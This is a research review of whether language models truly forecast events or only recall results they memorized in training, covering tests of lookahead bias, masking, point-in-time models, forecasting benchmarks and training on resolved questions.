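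Combining a state's polling average, its past lean and the national swing takes only a few additions. The forecast from the night before the 2024 election left only about 11 bits of uncertainty about the winners, so a perfect simulation of voters could save no more than that. Such a simulation would also help with county results, but training to predict text seems very unlikely to produce one. A model that writes out long reasoning or runs programs can use more computation on a forecast, but the same missing information would still limit it.

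Polls predict election results without doing much to cause them. Voters' opinions affect both the polls and the vote. If pollsters changed their methods and this raised every Republican figure by three points, a model that relied on the polling average would raise its forecast for the Republicans, although no voter had changed sides. The model also couldn't predict the effect of a new tax cut until polls had measured the reaction. A model based on the economy and the president's party might roughly predict that effect. It would be causal at the scale of the whole electorate, much as the model of gliders is causal at the scale of patterns.

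### Texts that help to separate causes

News articles contain much more than results, and some of it can distinguish between causal stories that fit the results equally well. News of a takeover, for example, is direct evidence about whether money makes a club stronger. Investors from Abu Dhabi bought Manchester City in 2008, and the club won its first Premier League title in 2012. The money came first, as in the story of the wealthy fan. A single case is weak evidence, since buyers may choose clubs that are about to improve, but a network trained on reports of many takeovers can compare them.

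Injury news is useful because the coach doesn't choose when injuries happen. An injury usually keeps a player out against strong and weak teams alike, so the results while Haaland is injured are a fairer guide to how much he matters than the results when his coach rests him. They are still an imperfect guide, because injuries are more common when a team plays often, and then the other players are tired too.

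Play-by-play accounts break a result into steps. They can show that a 3-0 match was level until the losing side had a player sent off, which the final score leaves out. To predict each line, a network has to represent how a red card changes the chances of a goal. The account also covers the same two teams before and after the card, which separates its effect from any tendency for weaker teams to receive more cards. The order of events rules out some causes, because a goal in the eightieth minute can't have caused a red card in the twentieth.

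Analysts often state causes outright. Choosing between the two stories about the Reds and the Blues takes one bit of information, which a million seasons of budgets and results could not supply. An article may supply it in a sentence by explaining that the Blues improved because they could afford better players. But a network also learns analysts' mistakes, just as it learns those of the pundits who write previews. After a defeat, for example, analysts can easily blame whichever good player was missing.

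## How to tell recall from forecasting

A language model asked about a past match may have been trained on the previews, the score and analysts' explanations of the score, any of which could lead it to the right winner. Researchers who test forecasting on past events therefore have to keep the memorized result from influencing the answer, or at least find out how much it contributed.

### Why a correct answer fits both skill and memory

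Lopez-Lira, Tang and Zhu (2025), in *The Memorization Problem*, prove that a model's answers alone can't show whether it recalled an outcome or forecast it. Suppose a researcher wants to know how well a model would have forecast economic growth at the end of 2010. The researcher needs the answer the same model would have given if its developer had trained it only on text up to that date. Nobody trained that model, so the researcher can question only the actual one, which was also trained on text about later years. Instructing it to ignore those years changes its input but not its parameters.

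The proof compares two possible worlds. In both, the actual model has the same parameters, receives the same instruction and gives the same answer, say that growth will exceed 2.5 percent. The worlds differ only in whether the model trained only on data up to 2010 would have given that answer or the opposite one. The researcher can't observe this difference, and so can't tell from the answer which world is real. Asking more questions doesn't help, because the same argument applies to each. Wrong answers are no more informative than right ones, since the model could be imitating what forecasters believed at the time.

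The only formal assumption is the mild one that some setting of the parameters would produce each possible answer. The result is so broad because the proof assumes nothing about how the actual model resembles the one that stopped at 2010. In practice, predicting scores far better than knowledge of football allows is still evidence of recall, but nobody can work out from those predictions how well the model would have done without the stored results.

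The problem doesn't arise when later events don't affect the answer, as when a model extracts the date from a match report. But some tasks only look like extraction. A model that lists the main risks in a company's 2007 report may pick out the ones that came true in 2008.

### Telling a model to ignore what it knows

The easiest remedy is an instruction to the model. Lopez-Lira and colleagues tried this on GPT-4o, an OpenAI model whose training text ends in October 2023. They asked for the first official estimate of American GDP growth in each quarter and checked whether the answer fell on the correct side of 2.5 percent, which about half of the quarters exceed. In the system message, a standing instruction placed before the user's question, they stated that the model's knowledge cutoff was December 2010. The last row of the table comes from a separate run without this instruction.

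| Quarters | Correct side of 2.5% | Average error (percentage points) |
|---|---|---|
| Before the instructed cutoff (1990–2010) | 97.6% | 0.11 |
| After the instructed cutoff (2011–2023) | 98.0% | 0.05 |
| After the real cutoff | 40% | 0.95 |

The model did slightly better on the quarters it was supposed to have no information about. The 40 percent is very rough because it comes from no more than six quarters. Two right answers out of five would be compatible with a true rate anywhere from about 5 to 85 percent. The model also always got the direction of change right in those quarters. Still, the drop is real, because a model that was right 98 percent of the time would miss three out of five less than once in 10,000 tries.

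Daily closing values of the S&P 500, an index of large American companies, provide a bigger sample. GPT-4o's average error was 0.6 percent before its real cutoff and 17 percent on the 292 later days for which it gave a value. Telling it to use only information available by the day before each close hardly changed either figure.

Repeating the 2010 cutoff in the user's question had more effect on the growth figures. GPT-4o then declined to answer for 38 of the 51 later quarters and got 9 of the other 13 right. This looks more like ignorance, but the model may only have been imitating it.

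A single word in the prompt can also keep a model from showing what it has stored. When Lopez-Lira and colleagues gave GPT-4o the two previous closing values of the S&P 500 and asked for the next one, it got the direction right 81 percent of the time. When they asked it to "forecast" the value, it was right 49 percent of the time, about the rate expected by chance, although the days still fell before its cutoff. Someone who had tried only the second wording would have concluded that the model had stored nothing, so a test of this kind can prove that a model recalls a result but can't rule it out.

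In *Simulated Ignorance Fails*, Li, Wang and colleagues (2026) tested whether nine models could follow an instruction to use only knowledge from before 2023. The models answered 477 yes-or-no questions from the forecasting site Metaculus. About 200 had resolved before the earliest of the models' knowledge cutoffs, and the rest resolved after the latest. Answers were graded by Brier score, the mean squared difference between the stated probability and the outcome (0 or 1), so lower is better. If the instruction had worked, the models would have scored about equally on both sets, but it removed only 48 percent of the gap in scores.

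The instruction removed 91 percent of the gap on business questions but only 33 percent on politics and geopolitics. Li and colleagues suggest that heavy coverage makes results harder to suppress, which fits the evidence that models store the results that appear most often in their training data.

Difficulty explains very little of the gap between the models' average scores on the older and newer questions, which were 0.11 and 0.24. Li and colleagues checked this using the predictions Metaculus users made in the first two weeks of each question. The users scored 0.232 on the older questions and 0.243 on the newer ones, so people found the two sets about equally hard.

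A further comparison tested two models on the same questions from the last quarter of 2024. DeepSeek-V3.2, a Chinese open-weight model whose training text covered those months, scored 0.136. GPT-5.1, an OpenAI model with a cutoff in September 2024, scored 0.204. Li and colleagues don't report the number of questions, and they treat the cutoff as the only difference between the models, which also differ in design and training. However, the two scored similarly on questions that neither had seen (0.23 for DeepSeek-V3.2 and 0.21 for GPT-5.1), so DeepSeek-V3.2 is probably not the better forecaster in general.

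A harder problem is that DeepSeek-V3.2 was also trained on the news leading up to the results. It could have forecast better because, for example, that news showed peace talks going well, even if its training data didn't include whether they succeeded. The comparison therefore can't separate the effect of having the results from the effect of having the background. The timing of each model's decline is better evidence, because missing results should hurt forecasts at once, while missing background should hurt them gradually as events move further from the cutoff. GPT-5.1's score worsened by about 0.13 at its own cutoff, and DeepSeek-V3.2's by about 0.17 at its cutoff a few months later.

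A model's written reasoning doesn't reveal the leak. Under the instruction, more than 98 percent of the reasoning that Li and colleagues checked contained no reference to later events, yet the gap remained. It was larger for models with extra training in reasoning (0.097) than for the others (0.067). Gemini-2.5-Pro, one of the reasoning-trained models, estimated the chance that Russia and Ukraine would have a lasting ceasefire by January 2024. Its reasoning described such ceasefires as rare and gave a starting point of 10 to 20 percent, and its final answer was 4 percent. That answer could come from sound judgment or from a memorized outcome with reasons added to support it.

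Developers could instead train a model further until it no longer reproduces later events. Lopez-Lira and colleagues extend their proof to this case. Researchers can't tell from the model's outputs whether it has lost the information or only learned not to reproduce it, so they would have to examine its parameters.

### Hiding names and dates

To stop a model from recalling the outcome, researchers have tried masking the names and dates in a text, but other details, such as Haaland's 100th home goal, can still identify the event.

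Lopez-Lira and colleagues tested masking on earnings calls, in which executives discuss a company's results with investors. They used an existing method to replace names, places, dates and numbers with placeholders, then asked GPT-4o which company the call came from and when it took place. GPT-4o correctly named the furniture maker Ethan Allen and the first quarter of 2018 from a passage about production delays, a large overseas order and the design of retail showrooms.

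| Masked calls from | Company identified | Year identified | Quarter and year identified |
|---|---|---|---|
| Apple | 100% | 96% | 93% |
| Microsoft | 100% | 62% | 1% |
| Large companies | 66% | 45% | 8% |
| Small companies | 31% | 33% | 6% |

A model can identify a company without recalling what happened next. To recall how a share price moved after a call, it also needs the date, and it rarely identified the quarter for companies other than Apple. Even a rough date can be enough, though, because a model that places a bank's call in 2008 can guess that the shares probably fell. A model can also recognize the company behind a text it has never read. Given a month of masked headlines about one company, GPT-4o named the company in 29 percent of cases after its knowledge cutoff, compared with 21 percent before. It presumably inferred the post-cutoff names from the kind of business involved.

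Heavier masking also removes information a forecaster needs. Lopez-Lira and colleagues point out that weak Chinese demand for a smartphone maker in late 2018 suggests Apple, while weak demand at an unnamed company is of little use for a forecast. As a compromise, they had GPT-4o rewrite each headline as one general sentence about its likely effect on the company, with any remaining details masked. The model could still identify Apple from these sentences 46 percent of the time, but it identified the year only 3.5 percent of the time and never the exact date. It correctly predicted whether the share price would rise that day 51 to 58 percent of the time for seven large technology companies.

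Lopez-Lira and colleagues count this as a failure, because the model could still identify some companies and industries and might have used what it knew about them. Their figures also allow a milder view, since predictions for five of the seven companies were more accurate after the knowledge cutoff than before it. This is weak evidence, because each company had only 16 to 36 days after the cutoff, but it gives no sign that recall explains the accuracy.

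### Measuring how likely recall is

Another approach is to assume that some results will leak and try to detect their effect. Gao, Jiang and Yan (2025), in *A Test of Lookahead Bias in LLM Forecasts*, use *lookahead bias* to mean the influence of later information on a supposed forecast. Their example is a headline from 28 July 2020 about a government loan to Kodak for making drug ingredients. The next day, Kodak's shares closed up 318 percent. A model that calls the headline good news may be inferring the loan's likely effect or recalling the surge.

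In the current version of the test, the researchers ask the model a second question. They give it only the company and the date, without the headline, and ask whether the share price went up or down that day. The model can answer "up", "down" or "unknown". The recall probability, R, is the total probability the model assigns to "up" and "down". Nothing in the question would help a forecaster, so a high R suggests that the model has stored something about that day.

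Gao and colleagues describe a contaminated forecast as

F = μ + γ·R·ε

where μ is what the headline justifies, ε is the part of the outcome that nobody could have foreseen, and γ is the extent to which stored results find their way into forecasts. If γ is zero, the model may remember a great deal without using it. To test this, they fit the outcome Y to

Y = β₁·F + β₂·R + β₃·(R·F)

A positive β₃ means that forecasts are more informative on the days the model seems to remember, which is what leakage would produce.

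They ran the test on Llama-3.3-70B, an open-weight model from Meta, with 91,357 headlines from 2012 to 2023. The model rated each headline as good, neutral or bad for the share price. On days with a recall probability of zero, each step up in the rating was associated with a next-day return 0.14 percentage points higher, compared with 0.30 points at a recall probability of one. So the headlines seemed to predict returns about twice as well when the model already remembered the day. A second test, on forecasts of companies' investment from earnings calls, found a smaller effect in the same direction.

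The average recall probability for the headlines peaked at 0.88 in 2020, when the pandemic made share prices swing widely. Good news may have moved prices more that year, which alone could make β₃ positive. A high recall probability may therefore partly reflect how eventful the day was.

The change at the knowledge cutoff is more convincing. Across 7,806 questions about days in 2024, after the cutoff, the recall probability stayed below one in 10,000. Gao and colleagues also report that β₃ was no longer statistically significant in 2024, but the regression could hardly have detected an effect when R was practically constant. The headline ratings still predicted returns that year, so recall can't account for all of the model's earlier success.

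This test detects leakage but does not correct for it, because β₃ indicates whether γ is above zero but not how large it is. Lopez-Lira and colleagues also reject keeping only the events with a recall probability near zero and treating those forecasts as genuine, since a result that one question fails to bring out may still influence the answer to another. The S&P 500 test, in which a single word made the difference, is a good reason to take this objection seriously.

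### Models that stop at a date

The most direct solution is to train a model only on text from before a given date, which is the model the non-identification proof shows is missing. In *Scaling Point-in-Time Language Models*, Kelly, Schwab and colleagues (2026) trained their networks on web text in date order and saved a version after each year's text from 2013 to 2024. Their largest model has 4 billion parameters and was trained on a trillion tokens. They also had to filter the instruction-following examples, because these can mention later events too.

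Two other series are smaller. *Instruction Tuning Chronologically Consistent Language Models* (2025) presents ChronoGPT-Instruct, whose earliest version used only text available up to 1999 for both its main training and its instruction training. *DatedGPT* (2026) also combines yearly cutoffs with instruction training. The table compares the 2024 versions of the basic models with ordinary models on tests of common sense and reading comprehension. DatedGPT has results for only four of the seven tests, so the last column averages those four for every model.

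| Model | Parameters | Limited by date | All seven tests | Four tests |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| ChronoGPT | 1.5 billion | Yes | 48.9% | 48% |
| DatedGPT | 1 to 2 billion | Yes | – | 53% |
| Kelly and colleagues, smaller | 1.5 billion | Yes | 53.8% | 55% |
| Kelly and colleagues, larger | 4 billion | Yes | 58.1% | 60% |
| Gemma-3-1B | 1 billion | No | 58.5% | 62% |
| Gemma-3-4B | 4 billion | No | 69.2% | 73% |

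Kelly and colleagues conclude that avoiding lookahead bias reduces performance very little. That seems to understate the loss, since their larger model scores about the same as an ordinary model a quarter of its size. They are probably right that the date limit itself doesn't cause the gap. The versions in the table were trained on text up to the end of 2024, so they can't have missed much that would help with common sense. The gap more likely comes from the amount and quality of training. Versions for earlier years were trained on less text, because each one is a stage in the same chronological training run.

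Models with a date limit can show that a forecast is possible without hindsight. Kelly and colleagues used theirs to choose stocks based on the news, and the resulting portfolios did almost as well as those from models without a date limit. This suggests that hindsight adds little in that task.

Models trained only on text from before a cutoff date are less useful for judging whether a particular large model is recalling or forecasting. The ChronoGPT-Instruct paper proposes measuring lookahead bias by comparing its models with ordinary ones of similar size. But if the ordinary model does better, its advantage may come from better training as well as from memorized outcomes. A 4-billion-parameter model whose training data ends in 2010 is also a poor substitute for a version of GPT-4o with the same cutoff, which nobody has trained.

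### Forecasts made in real time

The remaining option is to wait for new events. In *ChatMacro*, a working paper from the Federal Reserve Bank of San Francisco, Alam, Boyle and colleagues (2026) compared real-time forecasts with simulated ones. Every hour from May 2024 to June 2025, they asked GPT-4 Turbo, an older OpenAI model, to forecast American inflation for the current month and the next twelve. Later they asked the same question for dates from January 2019 to April 2024, telling the model to use only information available at the time.

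The researchers compared GPT-4 Turbo's estimates for the current month with those of the Cleveland Fed, which publishes a daily estimate before the official figure appears. In the table, a ratio of 2 means that GPT-4 Turbo's mean squared error was twice the Cleveland Fed's.

| Period | Squared error relative to the Cleveland Fed | Wrong direction of change |
|---|---|---|
| Simulated, before the knowledge cutoff | 2.2 | 24% |
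| Simulated, after the knowledge cutoff | 12.8 | 67% |
| Real time | 7.3 | 54% |

In the simulated past, the model followed the large rise and fall of inflation quite closely. In real time, its forecasts for the year ahead barely changed from month to month, regardless of how inflation moved. Its squared error was smaller than in the simulation, but only because inflation was much steadier, which is why the comparison with the Cleveland Fed matters.

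One set of simulated forecasts shows recall of the later outcome. Alam and colleagues set the date to May 2021 and asked for inflation a year later. Inflation had not passed 5 percent in the previous ten years, yet 17.5 percent of the answers were exactly 8.6 percent, close to the actual May 2022 figure of 8.53 percent. A forecaster might have expected prices to rise faster, but would be unlikely to give that value so often.

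The real-time results probably understate what the model could do with current information. It had no internet access, and by the end its training text was at least a year and a half old, while the Cleveland Fed was updating its estimates every day. When Alam and colleagues added the top ten search results to the question, the forecasts varied more but were not reliably more accurate.

The same price surge may have affected OpenAI's later models. *Inflation attitudes of large language models*, a Bank of England working paper, reports that GPT models with later release dates tended to give higher figures for perceived inflation. It concludes that the later models are unfit for simulating what people thought at the time.

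### What a clean test requires

A clean test uses results that came after all the model's training data, including data from later stages of training. Published cutoff dates are not always reliable. OpenAI's announcement of GPT-4 Turbo gave April 2023, while its documentation gave December. Gao and colleagues ask the model about dated events without providing any context, which can show where its recall stops, but only for the results they ask about.

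Nothing else in the test should reveal the result. If the model can search the web, it may find articles published after the event. Questions written after the event can also leak information, because people tend to ask about things that turned out to matter. Recording the forecasts before the events happen avoids both problems.

The test also needs a reference forecast for the same events, such as a base rate, a statistical model or human predictions. Otherwise a year with easier-to-predict events will look like an improvement in skill. If the aim is to compare forecasting ability, the reference should have access to the same information as the model being tested.

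Finally, the test needs enough events after the cutoff. Lopez-Lira and colleagues show that a small post-cutoff sample can't confirm that earlier success was genuine. The standard error of a measured accuracy p is about √(p(1 − p)/n) for n independent events. For an 80% chance of detecting a drop of ten percentage points, a researcher needs about 150 events. The Premier League plays that many matches in less than half a season, but collecting that many quarterly growth figures would take nearly four decades.

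Presidential elections are harder still because they come only every four years. The states also tend to swing together, so their 51 results provide far fewer than 51 independent tests. Developers will replace most models before they can be tested on a second election. A model trained only on text up to 2015 could be tested now on the elections of 2016, 2020 and 2024, but existing models of this kind are far smaller than the ones whose forecasts people most want to judge.

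## How well language models predict results they have not seen

Language models tested before the 104 matches of the 2026 World Cup could not have memorized the results. *WorldCupArena* (Wang, Gui and colleagues, 2026) collected predictions from 13 systems a day before each match. Nine had no web access but received a package of squads, recent form, statistics, news and, where available, betting odds. The other four received only the fixture and had to search for everything else. The baselines were the favorites of the bookmaker BetVictor, the most common prediction in a group of football fans, and the favorites on Polymarket, a prediction market where people bet on events.

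| Forecaster | Correct result (win, draw or loss) | Exact score |
|---|---|---|
| Claude Opus 4.7 with search | 70.7% | 17.2% |
| Claude Opus 4.7 with the package | 68.4% | 15.8% |
| The other 11 systems | 58.6–68.3% | 10.3–13.6% |
| Football fans | 69.7% | 15.6% |
| BetVictor | 68.3% | 16.3% |
| Polymarket | 65.4% | 8.7% |

The best system led the fans by one percentage point, which is about one match. Over 104 matches, chance typically shifts measured accuracy by four or five points, and the best of 13 systems probably had some luck. Wang and colleagues also warn that the baselines don't cover exactly the same matches or the same time before kickoff.

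Accuracy on exact scores was low mostly because chance has a large effect on football scores. Under a Poisson model, the most likely score has about a 12 percent chance when two average teams play, and 11 percent in the earlier example of City against Leeds. Most of the systems were right about that often.

A model that uses only team ratings predicts results about as well as the language-model systems. *Predicting the 2026 FIFA World Cup with Sufficient Dimension Reduction* (2026) combines six months of each team's Elo ratings with a Poisson model of goals. The best versions of the model correctly predicted about 68 percent of results at the 2018 and 2022 World Cups. For 2026, the model ranked Spain as the favorite, followed by Argentina, France and Brazil. All 13 language-model systems picked the same four teams as semifinalists. The actual semifinalists were Spain, Argentina, France and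 England. Four of the systems picked Spain as champion, and Spain won.

The systems therefore seem to rank teams much as a rating model does, but they may not have learned the ranking in training, because even those without web access could read about recent form and often the odds. Wang and colleagues tested three models both with the package and with the models' own searches. Each model scored higher overall with the package, by between 0.26 and 4.26 points out of 100. This comparison shows how well the models use information from different sources, but neither version shows what a model can predict from its training alone.

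All 13 systems also missed the same upsets. Each predicted that Spain would beat Cape Verde by three or four goals, and the match ended 0-0. Wang and colleagues present such cases as shared failures, but a good process model would also have picked Spain, since the betting market gave Spain an 89 percent chance of winning. The draw therefore had at most an 11 percent chance, which amounts to at least 3.2 bits of surprise that only knowledge of the result could have removed.

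Three of the models also updated their forecasts during some of the matches. After a goal, their accuracy in predicting the final result rose from 55–67 percent to 77–79 percent. A model could have learned from play-by-play accounts how a goal changes a team's chances, but simply predicting that the leading team will win would produce much of the same improvement.

### Questions without any background

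*Can LLMs Predict the Future?* (Li, Li and Cong, 2026) came much closer to testing only what models learn in training. It tested six models on 3,000 yes-or-no questions from Polymarket, without news, prices or web search. About half of the questions had resolved by the end of 2024, and the rest resolved on or after 30 June 2025. The table gives Brier scores, where lower is better.

| Forecaster | Stated knowledge cutoff | Resolved by end of 2024 | Resolved from 30 June 2025 |
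|---|---|---|---|
| Claude Opus 4.1 | March 2025 | 0.211 | 0.183 |
| Claude Sonnet 4.5 | July 2025 | 0.196 | 0.186 |
| Claude Sonnet 4.6 | January 2026 | 0.220 | 0.189 |
| Claude Opus 4.6 | August 2025 | 0.211 | 0.192 |
| Qwen2.5-32B | October 2023 | 0.231 | 0.210 |
| Qwen2.5-7B | October 2023 | 0.264 | 0.234 |
| Base rate | – | 0.233 | 0.216 |

The base rate gives every question the share of "yes" outcomes in its period, so a model can beat it only by using information about individual questions. On the later questions, the Claude models' squared error was 11 to 15 percent lower than the base rate's. Qwen2.5-32B did about as well as the base rate and clearly beat the smaller Qwen model, which did worse than the base rate. Newer Claude versions did not improve on older ones, and Opus 4.6 was slightly worse than Opus 4.1.

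This modest success probably understates what the models had learned. A process model needs current inputs as well as general knowledge. For example, a model may know how much the price of Bitcoin usually moves in a week, but it can't estimate the chance of a particular price next week without knowing today's. Similarly, if a model can only use the strengths football clubs had before its cutoff, its predictions will gradually get worse as those strengths change.

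Sports questions were among the weaker categories for the Claude models, with Brier scores between 0.195 and 0.208, compared with 0.123 to 0.166 on weather (lower is better). The gap may reflect how evenly the outcomes split in each category rather than less knowledge of sport, because the Brier score depends heavily on that split and Li and colleagues don't give a base rate for each category. Always answering 10 percent scores 0.09 if one question in ten resolves "yes", while always answering 50 percent scores 0.25 if half do.

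### Whether memory helped with the older questions

All six models scored a little worse on the older questions than on the newer ones. Li and colleagues conclude that the knowledge cutoff has little effect overall and matters mainly for prominent events.

Their later period still includes some results the models could have stored, because it begins before the stated cutoffs of three of the four Claude models. For Sonnet 4.5 and Opus 4.6 this affects about 50 questions at most, but about 42 percent of the later questions that Sonnet 4.6 answered had resolved before its stated cutoff. Even so, Sonnet 4.6 did no better than Sonnet 4.5 on the questions that both answered. Web text may mention most Polymarket results too rarely for a model to store them, and training text usually contains little about the last few months before the cutoff. Sonnet 4.6's stated cutoff could also be wrong. *Approximate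 Recall, Approximate Forecasts* (Bhaskara, Gupta and Yeon, 2026) puts it in early 2025.

Similar overall scores can also hide a change in how a model earned them. Li and colleagues divided the score of the Opus predictions into three parts, using a standard formula:

Brier score = reliability − resolution + uncertainty

Reliability measures how far the stated probabilities are from the actual frequencies, so lower is better. It was 0.023 for the older questions and 0.012 for the newer ones, so the model's probabilities were less accurate on the older questions. Uncertainty is the score from always forecasting the base rate. It was 0.233 for the older questions and 0.215 for the newer ones, because the older outcomes were more evenly split and so harder to predict. Resolution measures how well the forecasts separate questions with different outcomes, so higher is better. It was 0.048 for the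 older questions and 0.034 for the newer ones. The better separation on older questions could be because the model had memorized the results, although the 95 percent intervals for the two periods overlap slightly.

Bhaskara and colleagues found more direct evidence that models had stored results of this kind. They asked four models about some 1,300 Polymarket questions from 2023 and 2024 and told them to use any memory of the event. Sonnet 4.6 scored about 0.14, far better than the 0.220 it scored on the older questions in Li and colleagues' test. The two sets of questions differ, and Bhaskara and colleagues also supplied each bet's closing date and settlement rules. But a plain request for a probability may fail to bring out what a model has stored, as when a single word in the prompt hid GPT-4o's knowledge of the S&P 500.

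Li and colleagues used trading volume to measure how prominent an event was, and compared the most heavily traded third of the questions with the least traded third. The Claude models did slightly better on the heavily traded questions in the older period and slightly worse on them in the newer one. Li and colleagues attribute this reversal to memorized results, but memory is unlikely to be the main cause, because Qwen2.5-32B shows the reversal more strongly than three of the four Claude models, and Li and colleagues place both periods after its cutoff. Their records go back to 2021, however, so some of the older questions may predate that cutoff. The heavily traded questions may have been harder in the newer period. The differences are also small, at most 0.026, with only about 500 questions in each third.

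### Misremembered events

A model sometimes recalls a result correctly but gets a detail wrong. In one example from Bhaskara and colleagues, a model correctly recalls that Anna Sawai won best drama actress at the 76th Emmy Awards but dates the ceremony September 22 instead of September 15. They graded each recalled result as wrong, right with factual errors in the supporting details, or fully right. For each question to forecast, they found the ten past questions with the most similar wording and checked how well each model had recalled their results.

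Models forecast worse where they had confidently recalled the wrong outcome for similar events. A model's squared error was about 0.02 higher when one memory among the ten was wrong instead of partly correct, but only about 0.007 higher when it had no memory of the event. Fully correct memories gave no clear advantage over partly correct ones.

This pattern would make sense if models use past results to estimate hidden quantities, such as a team's strength. Knowing that Leeds lost to City helps a model judge how strong Leeds are, but the exact date hardly matters. A false memory of a Leeds win would be worse than no memory of the match, because it would push the estimate in the wrong direction.

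However, the study provides less evidence about unseen results than its conclusions suggest. Its main regression against actual outcomes used the questions from 2023 and 2024, which the models could also recall. A model that can recall ten similar events can probably recall the eleventh too.

The other questions were still open, with closing dates from September 2026 onward, so Bhaskara and colleagues instead compared the forecasts with Polymarket's prices, which can be wrong. Models that recalled similar events better gave forecasts closer to the price by squared distance, but the effect was not statistically significant on a logarithmic measure.

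Bhaskara and colleagues acknowledge that their design is observational. They compared different models on the same question, which rules out question difficulty as an explanation. But a model trained on more text about a topic could both remember it better and forecast it better, even if the memories contributed nothing to the forecasts.

### Comparisons with expert forecasters

Metaculus runs regular tournaments between automated forecasters, or bots, and a team of ten professionals. In spring 2026, 173 bots forecast on 297 questions. The professionals answered 99 of these, and the bots could not see their forecasts. Metaculus combined the forecasts of the ten bots that did best on the other questions and scored them against the professionals' combined forecasts. A negative score means that the professionals did better.

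| Tournament | Bot team's score against the professionals |
|---|---|
| Third quarter of 2024 | −11.3 |
| Fourth quarter of 2024 | −8.9 |
| First quarter of 2025 | −17.7 |
| Second quarter of 2025 | −20.0 |
| Spring 2026 | −1.3 |
| Summer 2026 | −0.3 |

On yes-or-no questions, the score is 100 times the difference between the natural logarithms of the probabilities the two teams gave the actual outcome. A score of −20 means about 0.29 more bits of surprise per question for the bots, and −0.3 means about 0.004. Wilson (2026), in *FutureEval Summer 2026 Results*, reports that the latest gap is far too small to show that the professionals were ahead. Four of the ten professionals still beat every individual bot, down from nine in the spring.

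ForecastBench, another continuing test, compares AI systems with *superforecasters*, people with outstanding records in forecasting tournaments. The Forecasting Research Institute's *AI models have likely reached parity with superforecasters on ForecastBench*, from July 2026, reports that several systems' results are now statistically indistinguishable from the superforecasters'. However, the human forecasts date from 2024, and Good Judgment's *Not So Fast* objects that the AI systems have kept improving while the human baseline has not been updated. Good Judgment sells superforecasters' services, but its objection is reasonable. The Institute acknowledged the problem and planned a new round of human forecasts for fall 2026.

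Half of ForecastBench's questions come from prediction markets and forecasting sites, and the standard prompt includes the current market price. *The Copier Line* (Dominus, 2026) tested whether forecasters improved on the price they saw. Of 527 entries, 442 did significantly worse than the price, and none did significantly better after a correction for the number of tests. On an index where always answering 50 percent scores 50, ForecastBench's own baseline models scored 51.5 without the price and 68.1 with it, but would have scored 70.9 by copying the price.

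Those baseline models get no news either, so without the price they have only their training and the question. The stronger systems also do much worse without news. *AIA Forecaster* (2025) describes a system whose results on ForecastBench were statistically indistinguishable from those of superforecasters. *AI forecasting in 2026*, which reviews Metaculus's analyses and other research, reports that the system's Brier score was 3.6 times as high without web search in a live test. With search, the system scored about 0.10 on 64 live questions. If the ratio comes from the same test, its score without search was about 0.36, worse than the 0.25 it would get by always answering 50 percent.

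So current information accounts for much of the success against experts. But training still matters, because some models forecast much better than others with the same kind of information. Metaculus enters its own bots, which share a prompt, have access to current news, and differ mainly in the language model. GPT-5.1 scores roughly 16 points higher than GPT-4o, which is about the same as the gap between the best of these models and the professionals in May 2026. These bots write out their reasoning, so the improvement may come from better reasoning as well as from a better model of events.

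Models also predict less accurately as their training text gets older. The same review cites a test built from daily news, in which accuracy on true-or-false questions fell by 21.5 percent over four years. Giving the models recent articles reduced the decline but didn't eliminate it, evidently because a few articles can't replace everything a model would have learned from more recent training.

### Training on resolved questions

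Developers can train a model to forecast instead of relying on what it picks up from ordinary text. The model reads a question, often with some news, and writes its reasoning and a probability. Once the outcome is known, the training procedure computes a reward, such as the negative of the Brier score, and makes reasoning that led to high rewards more likely.

The Brier score suits this purpose because a model can't improve its average reward by exaggerating. If an event has a true probability q and the model answers p, its expected score is

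(p − q)² + q(1 − q)

The second term doesn't depend on the answer, so the model does best by setting p equal to q. But the reward can be misleading on a single question. Someone who gave Spain an 89 percent chance of beating Cape Verde would have scored 0.79, and someone who answered 50 percent, 0.25. Only an average over many questions reliably gives the better forecaster a better score. *LLM-based Agents for Forecasting and Prediction* (2026), a survey, notes that such rewards can lead models to simply predict base rates. They may also encourage reasoning that merely justifies whatever happened.

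Training on past questions has improved small models considerably. *AI forecasting in 2026* reports that Foresight-32B scored 0.179 on Metaculus questions held out from its training, while Qwen3-235B, a model about seven times its size, scored 0.211 with prompting alone (lower is better). Foresight-32B also reached first place in a live ranking of sports forecasts. The company Mantic raised the score of gpt-oss-120b, an open-weight OpenAI model, from 38.6 to 45.8 on past Metaculus questions, about level with Google's Gemini 3 Pro. Many of these results come from past questions, so it is uncertain how well they would hold up on new ones.

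The trained models probably learned to make better use of knowledge they already had. The outcome of a yes-or-no question carries at most one bit of information, so 50,000 outcomes supply at most 50,000 bits. At 2 bits per parameter, a model with 32 billion parameters can hold 64 billion bits. A model could learn from the outcomes how much weight to give the status quo or how confident to be, but they contain far too little information for it to learn politics or football from scratch.

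Training on resolved questions can also reward recall, because a model whose original training text included the outcome can earn the highest reward by remembering it and inventing a justification. *OracleProto* (Ma, Ruan and colleagues, 2026) addresses the same problem in testing by admitting a past question only if the model's cutoff falls on or before the assumed forecast date and that date comes before the outcome. The stated cutoff may still be inaccurate, but a similar rule for training would remove most of the opportunity for recall, because the outcome would usually be new to the model the first time it saw each question.
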